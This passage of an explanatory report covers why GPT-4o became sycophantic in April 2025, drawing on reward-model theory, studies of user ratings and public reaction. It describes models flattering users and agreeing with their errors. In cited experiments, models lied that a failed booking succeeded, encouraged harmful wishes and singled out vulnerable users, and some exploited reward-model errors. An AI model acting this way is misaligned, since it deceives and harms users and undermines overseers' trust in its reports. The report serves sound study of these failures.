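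Raters who mildly prefer agreement can still produce a reward that discourages it, if they reject the worst agreeing answers often enough. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are negative, so the reward model scores it lower than correction on average. When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the guarantee holds only if the bias is larger than the reward model's error.

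Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement over correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. The researchers then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement rose on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the others. The reward models therefore favored correction on most questions, but these questions had checkable answers, unlike a request for comments on a poem.

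Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, just large enough to bring agreement back to the starting model's level. They prove that this disturbs the rest of training as little as possible. In the toy example with weightings of 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.2, and flattery returns from 27% to 20%. But with weightings of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is zero, because 14% is already below the starting level. The remedy as stated would therefore not prevent a model from becoming much more flattering than the previous release. To prevent this, a developer would have to aim for the previous release's 3%, which takes a penalty of 0.8.

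The penalty also requires a detector of endorsement during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They did not test the penalty in a full training run.

### Learning a score from single ratings

Thumbs data rate single answers rather than comparing two, so the Bradley–Terry result does not apply directly to the reward model that Lambert supposed OpenAI had trained on them. When users compare two answers to the same prompt, their mood and the difficulty of the task affect both answers equally. Single ratings lack this control. People who ask for birthday poems may press thumbs-up for almost anything, and people stuck on a tax form may press thumbs-down. If birthday poems also tend to be warmer, a reward model could learn that warmth earns approval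 and then give higher scores to effusive answers about tax.

Lambert suspected a problem here that researchers call over-optimization. It occurs when a score only approximates what the developer wants and training optimizes it so strongly that the model exploits the score's errors. Suppose one answer in a thousand gushes, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 4, while ordinary answers score 1. If *β* is 1, training raises the share of gushing answers from 0.1% to 2%. The share reaches 29% if *β* is 0.5 and exceeds 99% if *β* is 0.25. The average score rises each time, so a developer watching only the score would see steady progress.

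Lambert also wrote that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one", meaning that it raises whichever score is easiest to raise. The exact solution doesn't depend on how easy each score is to raise, but real training stops short of that solution, and a model can probably learn to praise sooner than it can learn to be right more often. The remark is plausible as a description of how training proceeds, though "always" is too strong for a claim that Lambert doesn't support with an experiment.

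### When the person who asks also judges

Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, on whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. Schulman considers this choice important and understudied, and thinks sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling". Someone who believes the Earth is flat will see a correction as a mistake and mark it down, whereas a separate judge would probably not share the belief. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

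Shapira and colleagues make the same conjecture but did not test it. They add that a judge may also prefer a supportive answer even without sharing the user's belief, and that using separate judges would not remove that preference.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, used an AI grader to measure how much preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user in three sets of human judgments. In Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which came from paid crowdworkers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which came from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result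 in all three.

When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, which fits Schulman's view. Yet the gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, even though its crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests themselves. The three collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who judges.

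The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where the user was right, which counts against the simple idea that people just reward flattery. Even so, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many such cases may learn that agreement is generally rewarded, and so also agree with users who are wrong.

### Who clicks, and on what

Most answers get no rating. Lambert thinks people obviously press thumbs-down out of frustration, but has "long wondered who regularly clicks the thumbs up button". *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, in which daily users were more likely than others to have given thumbs ratings. The sample was not representative, since the researchers had looked for people who had given feedback. The paper also notes that users could not change a rating after submitting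 it. Someone who learned a month later that ChatGPT's praise for a business plan had been misplaced could not take back the thumbs-up.

Ratings can badly misstate how satisfied users are. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings put satisfaction at 34%. The corrected figure was 83%, because unhappy users were much more likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan took these figures from an earlier filing of their own, and they tested their correction method on simulated ratings.

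User ratings can teach a model to flatter when flattering answers attract clicks at a different rate from candid ones. An excess of complaints alone would not, because it could lower the scores of all answers alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of 1,000 candid answers and a set of 1,000 flattering ones each satisfy 800 users and disappoint 200. In each set, 5% of the disappointed users press thumbs-down, giving 10 clicks. Of the satisfied users, 1% press thumbs-up after a candid answer and 3% after a flattering one, because they enjoy the praise. The candid answers then have 8 thumbs-up out of 18 ratings (44%), and the flattering ones have 24 out of 34 (71%). A reward model trained on these ratings would score flattery higher, although both sets satisfied the same number of people. Some answers are more likely than others to draw any reaction, a problem that *Unbiased Reward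 Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) also identifies in signals such as whether a user copies an answer.

Users can also praise a model for the wrong behavior. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied comments that users typed during conversations, not thumbs ratings. Praise was rare, and the prompts that preceded it were slightly more toxic than average. Reading the examples, the researchers found users thanking models for not refusing improper requests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of conversations with Claude, reports that users rated conversations more favorably when those conversations had greater potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation.

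User feedback is still useful. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) shows that models fix specific faults in their answers significantly more often when given the user's feedback, and that AI judges often fail to detect the improvement. However, a comment that names a fault contains far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and using it to revise one answer does not train the model to produce answers that users approve of.

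### Testing with the signal used in training

The toy models show how flattery could look like improvement in OpenAI's A/B test. If the company had tested all three models and counted approval as the thumbs signal does, the models would have scored 3%, 14% and 27%, and the most flattering one would have won. A larger test would not have helped, because it would only have measured the same quantity more precisely. A test can catch a fault in a training signal only if it doesn't share that fault. For example, testers can ask the model questions whose correct answers they already know.

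*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) shows that user approval can be a poor guide to accuracy. Naveed and Fain gave one model different system prompts and repeatedly challenged its answers. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special prompt, and 8.7% when told to put agreement first. Separately, about 400 people each used one version, either to discuss policy or to get comments on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less satisfying and less respectful than the others. Ratings of the ordinary version and the most sycophantic one did not differ significantly.

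An approval test would therefore have counted against the most accurate version and might have missed the drop from 59.6% to 8.7%. Each study had roughly 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences in ratings. The result also complicates the theory, because flattery beyond the model's ordinary level did not detectably increase approval.

The other measures in OpenAI's A/B tests, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, can have the same bias. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*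 (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. That is a stated intention, but it is consistent with the higher daily return rate that employees reported for HH.

### What the theory leaves open about April

The mathematics makes OpenAI's explanation credible but doesn't confirm it. It also suggests how fresher data and memory could have contributed, although neither is a reward signal. Fresher data could have made the model more flattering before reinforcement learning began. In the toy example, with weightings of 0.6 and 0.4, raising the starting share of flattery from 20% to 30% raises the final share from 14% to 22%. Memory adds remembered details to prompts. If OpenAI built its primary reward signal mainly from conversations without such details, the signal may have been less reliable on prompts that included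 them. OpenAI has not said whether either happened.

Training can also produce flattery without user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using scores from an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they de-emphasized them. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Still, a similar mechanism could help explain the earlier flattery in GG.

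Even exact measurements of flattery before and after the update would not identify the cause. In the toy example, a rise from 3% to 14% can come from changing the weightings to 0.6 and 0.4. Without any thumbs signal, it can also come from a starting model that flatters 55% of the time or from raising *β* from 0.5 to 2.5. To tell these causes apart, an outsider would need the weightings, the starting model and the strength of the penalty.

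## What experiments show about training on user approval

No public experiment has reproduced OpenAI's April 2025 addition of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training. Researchers have instead tested parts of the process. They have examined which answers people prefer and reward models score highly, trained models on simulated ratings and, in one case at Meta, trained a chatbot on clicks from its users.

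### What raters and preference models favor

Well before the April update, researchers suspected that human feedback encourages sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

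To see whether human judgments could be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices when the others stayed the same. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

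Sharma and colleagues next examined the preference model behind Claude 2, a reward model learned from comparisons. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they had it score an answer that endorsed the user's mistake and one that corrected it. When the correction gave no explanation, the endorsement scored higher 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had made the endorsements unusually persuasive by keeping the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary flattery would probably score lower.

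Crowdworkers who compared the same endorsements of misconceptions with the full explanations mostly preferred the explanations, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Unlike ChatGPT users, they had not stated the misconceptions themselves. They also saw a good correction beside each endorsement, whereas a ChatGPT user normally sees only one answer. In these respects, the experiment probably understates how much thumbs ratings favor agreement.

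Two forms of sycophancy increased as Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this preference model. Claude 2's comments on an argument depended more on whether the user liked the argument, and it more often repeated a user's error, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. Both forms were already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

### Training on simulated thumbs

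About five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by a second language model, which marked especially good and bad conversations. The researchers then retrained the model on those marks with KTO, a method that learns from single ratings and doesn't need paired comparisons. They repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

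| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step | A pleasant short-term result after taking it | To omit the drawbacks |
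| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had gone through safety training and behaved well in almost every case. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds of training, and also appeared in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

The model's bad answers are not very surprising, since the researchers had designed these users to reward bad answers. The result was less predictable when they mixed users in the therapy setting, making 98% reward sound advice and only 2% reward encouragement of harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize the 2% from background details in the conversation and gave that encouragement almost only to them. At first, those details implied that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still targeted them when the researchers used other cues.

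A model can target particular users in this way only if it knows something about them. Williams and colleagues mention ChatGPT's memory as one possible source of such information. There is no evidence that GPT-4o targeted particular users in April, when its flattery was obvious to a wide range of people.

The researchers tested several remedies, with mixed results. Mixing in general safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having GPT-4o mini discard harmful conversations before training helped more in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead learned to talk users out of traveling, which is harder to detect.

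Standard tests mostly failed to detect the damage. On sycophancy questions from Sharma and colleagues, the trained models often scored about the same as before, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April, but these results suggest that such a test might detect general flattery and miss flattery aimed at a few people. An AI judge could recognize openly harmful answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, but outsiders don't have a company's training prompts.

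It is uncertain how much of this applies to ChatGPT. Real users do not follow a script, unlike those in the experiment. Apart from the runs with added safety data, Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings alone, whereas OpenAI combined thumbs data with other signals. The models in the experiment were also trained in repeated rounds on ratings of their own latest answers, and OpenAI has not said that its April model was. The experiment is evidence of what strong training on exploitable ratings can do, but it does not estimate how often real ratings are exploitable.

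### Meta's Love button

Meta has published the closest parallel to OpenAI's thumbs signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Love Reactions, the hearts that people can give to answers in the Meta AI chatbot. People give them to about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers collected a million examples, raising the share of answers with a Love Reaction to 10%. They then trained a small version of Llama 3 to predict, from the answer and up to ten turns of conversation, whether the user would give a Love Reaction. An answer without one counted as a negative example, whether the user had disliked it or hadn't reacted. Given one loved and one unloved answer, the predictor scored the loved one higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love Reactions.

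Han and colleagues also considered thumbs ratings. Among new users, a thumbs-up rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. The figure for Love Reactions was 8%, and a higher thumbs-down rate was associated with 7% lower odds. People who like a product both praise it and come back, so this does not show that getting more thumbs-up ratings makes users return. It does suggest that ratings and return visits, both measured in OpenAI's A/B tests, were not independent and would often favor the same model.

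The paper also supports Lambert's view that a company could build a reward model from single ratings. In a side experiment, Meta's researchers took paired comparisons, threw away one answer from each pair and labeled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. But the labels came from people who had compared two answers to the same prompt, and real thumbs ratings lack that control.

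Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, changing only the weight given to the Love score. The helpfulness and safety scores, learned from expert annotators' comparisons, kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each score applied to answers to its own set of prompts, so no answer had to satisfy all three. Each version took one to two days to train on 256 Nvidia H100 chips and answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

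| Version | Love weighting | Love Reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. Meta's 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from less than 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, when a few people who click often could account for many of the hearts.

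Users often pressed Love as a conversation ended, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a Love reaction. So the model learned to say goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes did so turn after turn, for example when a user typed gibberish. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. OpenAI's HH reportedly had the opposite fault and pushed too hard to keep people talking. An approval signal can therefore produce different habits depending on when and why people click.

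The clearest change was in tone, with answers becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Love Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The Love predictor was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalized proper refusals, since users rarely respond to a refusal with a Love Reaction. The researchers relied on the safety score to correct this, much as OpenAI says its primary reward signal had restrained sycophancy. The correction seems to have been incomplete, because safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both Love-trained versions.

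Han and colleagues did not test whether the model agreed more with users' mistakes, so their results don't show that training on Love reactions caused sycophancy. But the aggressive version would have won the live test if Love reactions were the only measure, despite its lower helpfulness and repeated goodbyes. The researchers preferred the moderate version and suggested that future training should reward Love only in answers that already score well for helpfulness, so that charm could not make up for a poor answer.

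### Whether people approve of unwarranted agreement

Meta's users rewarded warmth, but sycophancy also involves siding with users when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States that tested how people respond to this behavior.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged their side to be wrong, then read a reply that backed or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the source 6–9% more. They also became more certain of being in the right, by about 25% in the live conversations, and about 10% less willing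 to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

One experiment also varied the tone of the reply. A warmer, more human style alone did not significantly change ratings of quality or willingness to return, so people seem to have been rewarding the endorsement rather than the tone. Meta's results point more towards tone, but they rely on Love Reactions, which users rarely give and often click when saying a friendly goodbye, whereas the Science researchers asked every participant for ratings.

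In the live experiment, as with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, the person with the problem also judged the answer. However, the researchers did not train a model on the ratings, and they compared support only with disapproval. They found that people often read neutral replies as support. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism, which a more tactful correction might avoid.

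People may not notice sycophancy when they work on technical problems. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 beginners debugged two machine-learning programs, each using one chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and another that corrected them. They performed significantly worse with the first, yet rated both about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71% said they noticed no difference. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings, but Naveed and Fain's larger experiments also found no significant difference between an ordinary model and a highly sycophantic one. Thumbs data from such conversations might not reward sycophancy much, but it would not penalize it either. If training taught the model to agree in personal conversations, these ratings would do little to stop it from agreeing in technical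 ones too.

The preference for agreement may also depend on how much the subject matters to the person judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement overall, but its size varied with the stakes of the user's claim. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, the gap in favor of agreeable answers was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 points for high-stakes ones. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers judged, the gap fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes ones. This fits the idea that people are less impartial about their own problems, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

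### Reward models that reduced flattery

Optimizing for a reward model can also make answers less sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, measured how much a model's comments on a poem depended on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. They drew up to 32 comments from an open model, OpenChat-3.5, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). As the number of candidates rose, the chosen comments depended less on the user's opinion when the reward model was Starling-RM, but more when it was UltraRM.

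Starling-RM had learned only from AI judgments, while UltraRM's training data also included human ones. Papadatos and Freedman are cautious about attributing the difference in sycophancy to human approval, noting that the AI behind Starling-RM's data was itself inclined to sycophancy. Starling-RM was also smaller and may not have been capable enough to learn a preference for flattery. Because the two reward models differ in both size and data, comparing them cannot establish whether human approval caused the difference. Nor does the comparison show that training on user approval reduces sycophancy, since Starling-RM used no human ratings.

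The result also changed with the training method. Starling-LM's developers trained it from OpenChat-3.5 using reinforcement learning, with Starling-RM as the reward model. It was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. The test used only 100 poems, so the increase could be due to chance, but Sharma and colleagues had found a similar difference between methods. Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's preference model made a model repeat users' errors less often, but this behavior increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

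A possible reason is that best-of-N sampling only chooses among answers to one prompt, whereas in reinforcement learning a habit learned in casual conversation can spread to comments on poetry. Neither paper tested this. Sharma and colleagues also started the two procedures from different models. Even so, developers should not assume that a reward model that selects candid answers in a quick sampling test is safe for training.

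A reward model can also reduce sycophancy but still leave too much of it. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic about the hardest misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers for each and kept the one the Claude 2 preference model scored highest. About 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth, choosing from the same answers, would have cut that to about 25%.

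Papadatos and Freedman had more success by changing the reward. They trained a simple detector on UltraRM's internal activity to score sycophancy, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. Best-of-N sampling with the corrected reward made comments less sycophantic, whereas the original reward had made them more so. They did not test the corrected reward in reinforcement learning.

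An AI judge's effect on agreement also depends on the value it is told to emphasize. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values at random, instead of picking ones likely to reward agreement, telling a judge to emphasize the value increased unwarranted agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Some instructions for the hand-picked values explicitly rewarded agreement. For "social harmony", the judge rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

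### Sycophancy without approval training

Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on anyone's approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 models from five families, including base models and their post-trained versions. They asked multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a line such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability the model gave each option.

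Whether a suggestion changes a model's answer depends on how much it lowers the odds the model gives that answer and how confident the model was beforehand. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 80% and a wrong one 20%. The log-odds in favor of the right option are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so a suggestion that lowers them by 1.5 changes the answer. If the model starts at 95%, the log-odds are 2.94, and the same suggestion lowers the probability of the right option only to 81%. The model appears to resist the suggestion, even though its log-odds fell by the same amount. Post-training tends to make models more confident, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic.

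Yao and colleagues measured the two quantities separately and found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Backing down in conversation came from post-training instead. When a user objected without giving a reason, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. This included models whose post-training had so far only taught them to imitate good answers, so the habit can arise before any training on preferences. However, the models were fairly small and chose among lettered options, so effusive praise in open conversation may develop differently.

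Information about the user can also make a chatbot agree more, without any retraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to provoke unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the invented sender directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. When a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding separated the profile from the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.87 points.

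ChatGPT's memory may therefore have worsened the April flattery for some users, as OpenAI acknowledged. But the researchers tailored each message to its profile, so the effect of ordinary saved memories is probably smaller than the averages. Memory alone also can't explain why users noticed a sudden change in late April, because OpenAI had extended the feature two weeks earlier.

### When approval training produces sycophancy

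Approval training is most likely to increase sycophancy when raters prefer agreement to correction and no other reward signal penalizes agreement on the same kind of prompt. This is a practical version of the condition that Shapira and colleagues derived, that agreeing answers must score higher than corrections. Users seem to prefer agreement in disputes where they are at fault, but they may not when they fail to notice a technical error. People who have not made the mistake themselves usually choose a well-explained correction. Whether another reward signal penalizes agreement depends on the developer. General safety data barely restrained the models that Williams and colleagues trained, because the simulated users kept rewarding harm in situations the safety data did not correct.

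The weighting also matters, but no safe level is known. Meta's weights of 0.1 and 0.3 apply to its own scores and prompts, and OpenAI's scores may use quite different scales.

ChatGPT users give thumbs ratings to answers to their own questions, often about personal matters, so the conditions for sycophancy were probably present in April. The size of the effect is unknown because no public study has trained a model on real thumbs ratings and compared its sycophancy with that of an otherwise identical model trained without them. Any company that collects such ratings could run that experiment.

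## How people outside OpenAI noticed the change

People outside OpenAI could judge the April update only from ChatGPT's answers and a short announcement. Users still noticed the flattery within about two days of the full release, though many blamed the wrong part of the system. A milder rise in flattery earlier that spring had drawn much less public attention.

### From announcement to admission

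On Friday 25 April, Altman announced on X that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the company gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted that OpenAI had, as usual, provided no detailed changelog. OpenAI had said earlier that it lacked good methods for tracking subtle changes in behavior, and had called updating a model an "artisanal, multi-person effort". After the rollback, it conceded that its release notes had included too little information.

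Less than ten minutes after Altman's post, a user on X complained that the chatbot had been feeling "very yes-man like lately". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon answered "yeah it glazes too much" (slang for praising someone excessively) and promised a fix, according to Peters in *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*. The rollout finished the same day.

The word "lately" suggests that this user had noticed a longer trend. *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* (Romero, 2025) likewise describes complaints on X that started with an anonymous account called Near, built up over about ten days, and rose steeply after the update. The earliest complaints must therefore have been about the previous version, GG, unless the people complaining were in the A/B test of HH.

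Over the weekend, users posted screenshots. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes one in which a user told GPT-4o that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model replied that this was "incredibly powerful" and said the user was claiming "not just connection to God but identity as God". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) cites a BBC News report of a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of a user for coming off their medication.

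Willison's (2025) favorite example was a Reddit post about a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. GPT-4o called the plan "genius" and, according to the post's title, recommended investing $30,000 in it. Other examples were less striking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", which a polite chatbot might also have said.

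Screenshots can't show how common a behavior is, because people post the most extreme answers they get. Saved memories or personal instructions may also have shaped an answer without appearing in the screenshot. But these differ between users, so they can't easily explain why so many people reported the same change at the same time. The Reddit user had also shared the prompt, so others could try it.

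On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that the last couple of GPT-4o updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he said they also had some very good parts. OpenAI staff had reached a similar conclusion by that day, but the company has not said how much the posts on X and Reddit influenced them.

The reaction was puzzling because users in the A/B test had liked the same model. The Vox writer Kelsey Piper had guessed that result before OpenAI disclosed it. In a post that Nolan quotes, Piper compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then angered customers. Piper wrote that flattering answers probably win a side-by-side comparison, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. This explanation fits the preference for HH's answers, but it fits less well with the report that people in the test came back to HH more often, since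 they would have met the flattery day after day.

The people who complained may also have differed from the average user. Romero suspected that most people accept flattery as long as it isn't obvious, while an influential minority wants an AI to challenge its ideas. Publicity could have mattered too, because users in the A/B test saw only the praise for their own ideas, but after the release they could see ChatGPT praising someone else's joke in the same terms. No one has published a test of any of these explanations.

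### The system prompt theory

Outsiders wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained the flattery into the model or caused it with an instruction. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin announced a first fix and wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". This seemed to settle the question. The next day, Willison published the old and new system prompts, and the old instruction to match the user's "vibe" appeared to be the cause.

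The theory that the "vibe" line was to blame was reasonable, because a model that matches its user's tone might well answer a grandiose message in kind, and an OpenAI employee had pointed to the system prompt. On 30 April Willison noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the theory but decided to believe it "in the absence of a denial". Romero wrote that the comparison showed exactly what OpenAI had changed to bring ChatGPT back to normal. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, also reported the comparison, but thought the problem probably involved more than a few words.

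OpenAI later confirmed that the theory was wrong. In a correction to the original post, Willison noted that other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer. If so, the line cannot by itself explain a sudden change. It could still have made the sycophancy worse if the retrained model responded to it more strongly than the old one did, but OpenAI has published no test of HH with and without the line.

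Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once a company has fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, the sycophancy is in the weights and a prompt cannot simply switch it off, The Decoder reported on 29 April. Romero read Parakhin's remark that "sycophancy RLHF is needed" as a sign that OpenAI had told its paid raters to reward flattery. On 2 May, OpenAI pointed instead to ratings from ordinary users.

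A change to the prompt can reduce flattery that comes from the weights, which makes the cause harder to identify. OpenAI wrote that it had changed the prompt on Sunday night to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". If the patch worked, users would have seen the flattery fall and naturally blamed the old prompt. The invented rates below illustrate the problem.

| Weights | Flattering answers with the old prompt | Flattering answers with the new prompt |
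|---|---|---|
| GG (late March) | 5% | 3% |
| HH (April) | 15% | 8% |

In this example, retraining caused the rise from 5% to 15%, and the prompt caused the later fall to 8%. A user who started paying attention over the weekend would have seen only the fall. To separate the two effects, a tester has to change the weights while keeping the prompt the same, then change the prompt while keeping the weights the same.

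OpenAI's programming interface (API), which lets developers connect their own software to its models, normally makes this easier because developers can write their own system prompt. But Neowin reported that the April version was at first available only in ChatGPT. A day later, The Decoder wrote that the API name "chatgpt-4o-latest" still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. Both reports could be right if OpenAI updated the API after ChatGPT, but testers that weekend could not be sure which version of the model the API was using.

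### The drift that few people reported

GPT-4o had already become more flattering before the April update, without a comparable outcry. OpenAI announced the late-March version, GG, in a single tweet. As Willison recorded at the time, the company promised that GG would follow detailed instructions better, solve harder technical problems, show more "intuition and creativity" and use fewer emojis. GG soon took second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes between answers. The announcement gave users no reason to look for flattery, and LM Arena voters may even have favored it.

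The main early warning was the wave of emails to Altman and other leaders in March, but the senders were enthusiastic. OpenAI released GG only late that month, so some of the emails were probably about even earlier versions.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but that the company did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. It therefore didn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

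When a model changes suddenly, many users notice at once because they can compare today's answers with last week's. If flattery grows a little with each update, users get used to it. Those who enjoy it most, and may be most at risk from it, have the least reason to complain. Public complaints are therefore a fairly good way to detect an abrupt, irritating change, but a poor way to detect a gradual one that people like. Comparing answers to a fixed set of test questions would reveal either kind of change, if someone had kept the earlier answers.

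### Tests for flattery

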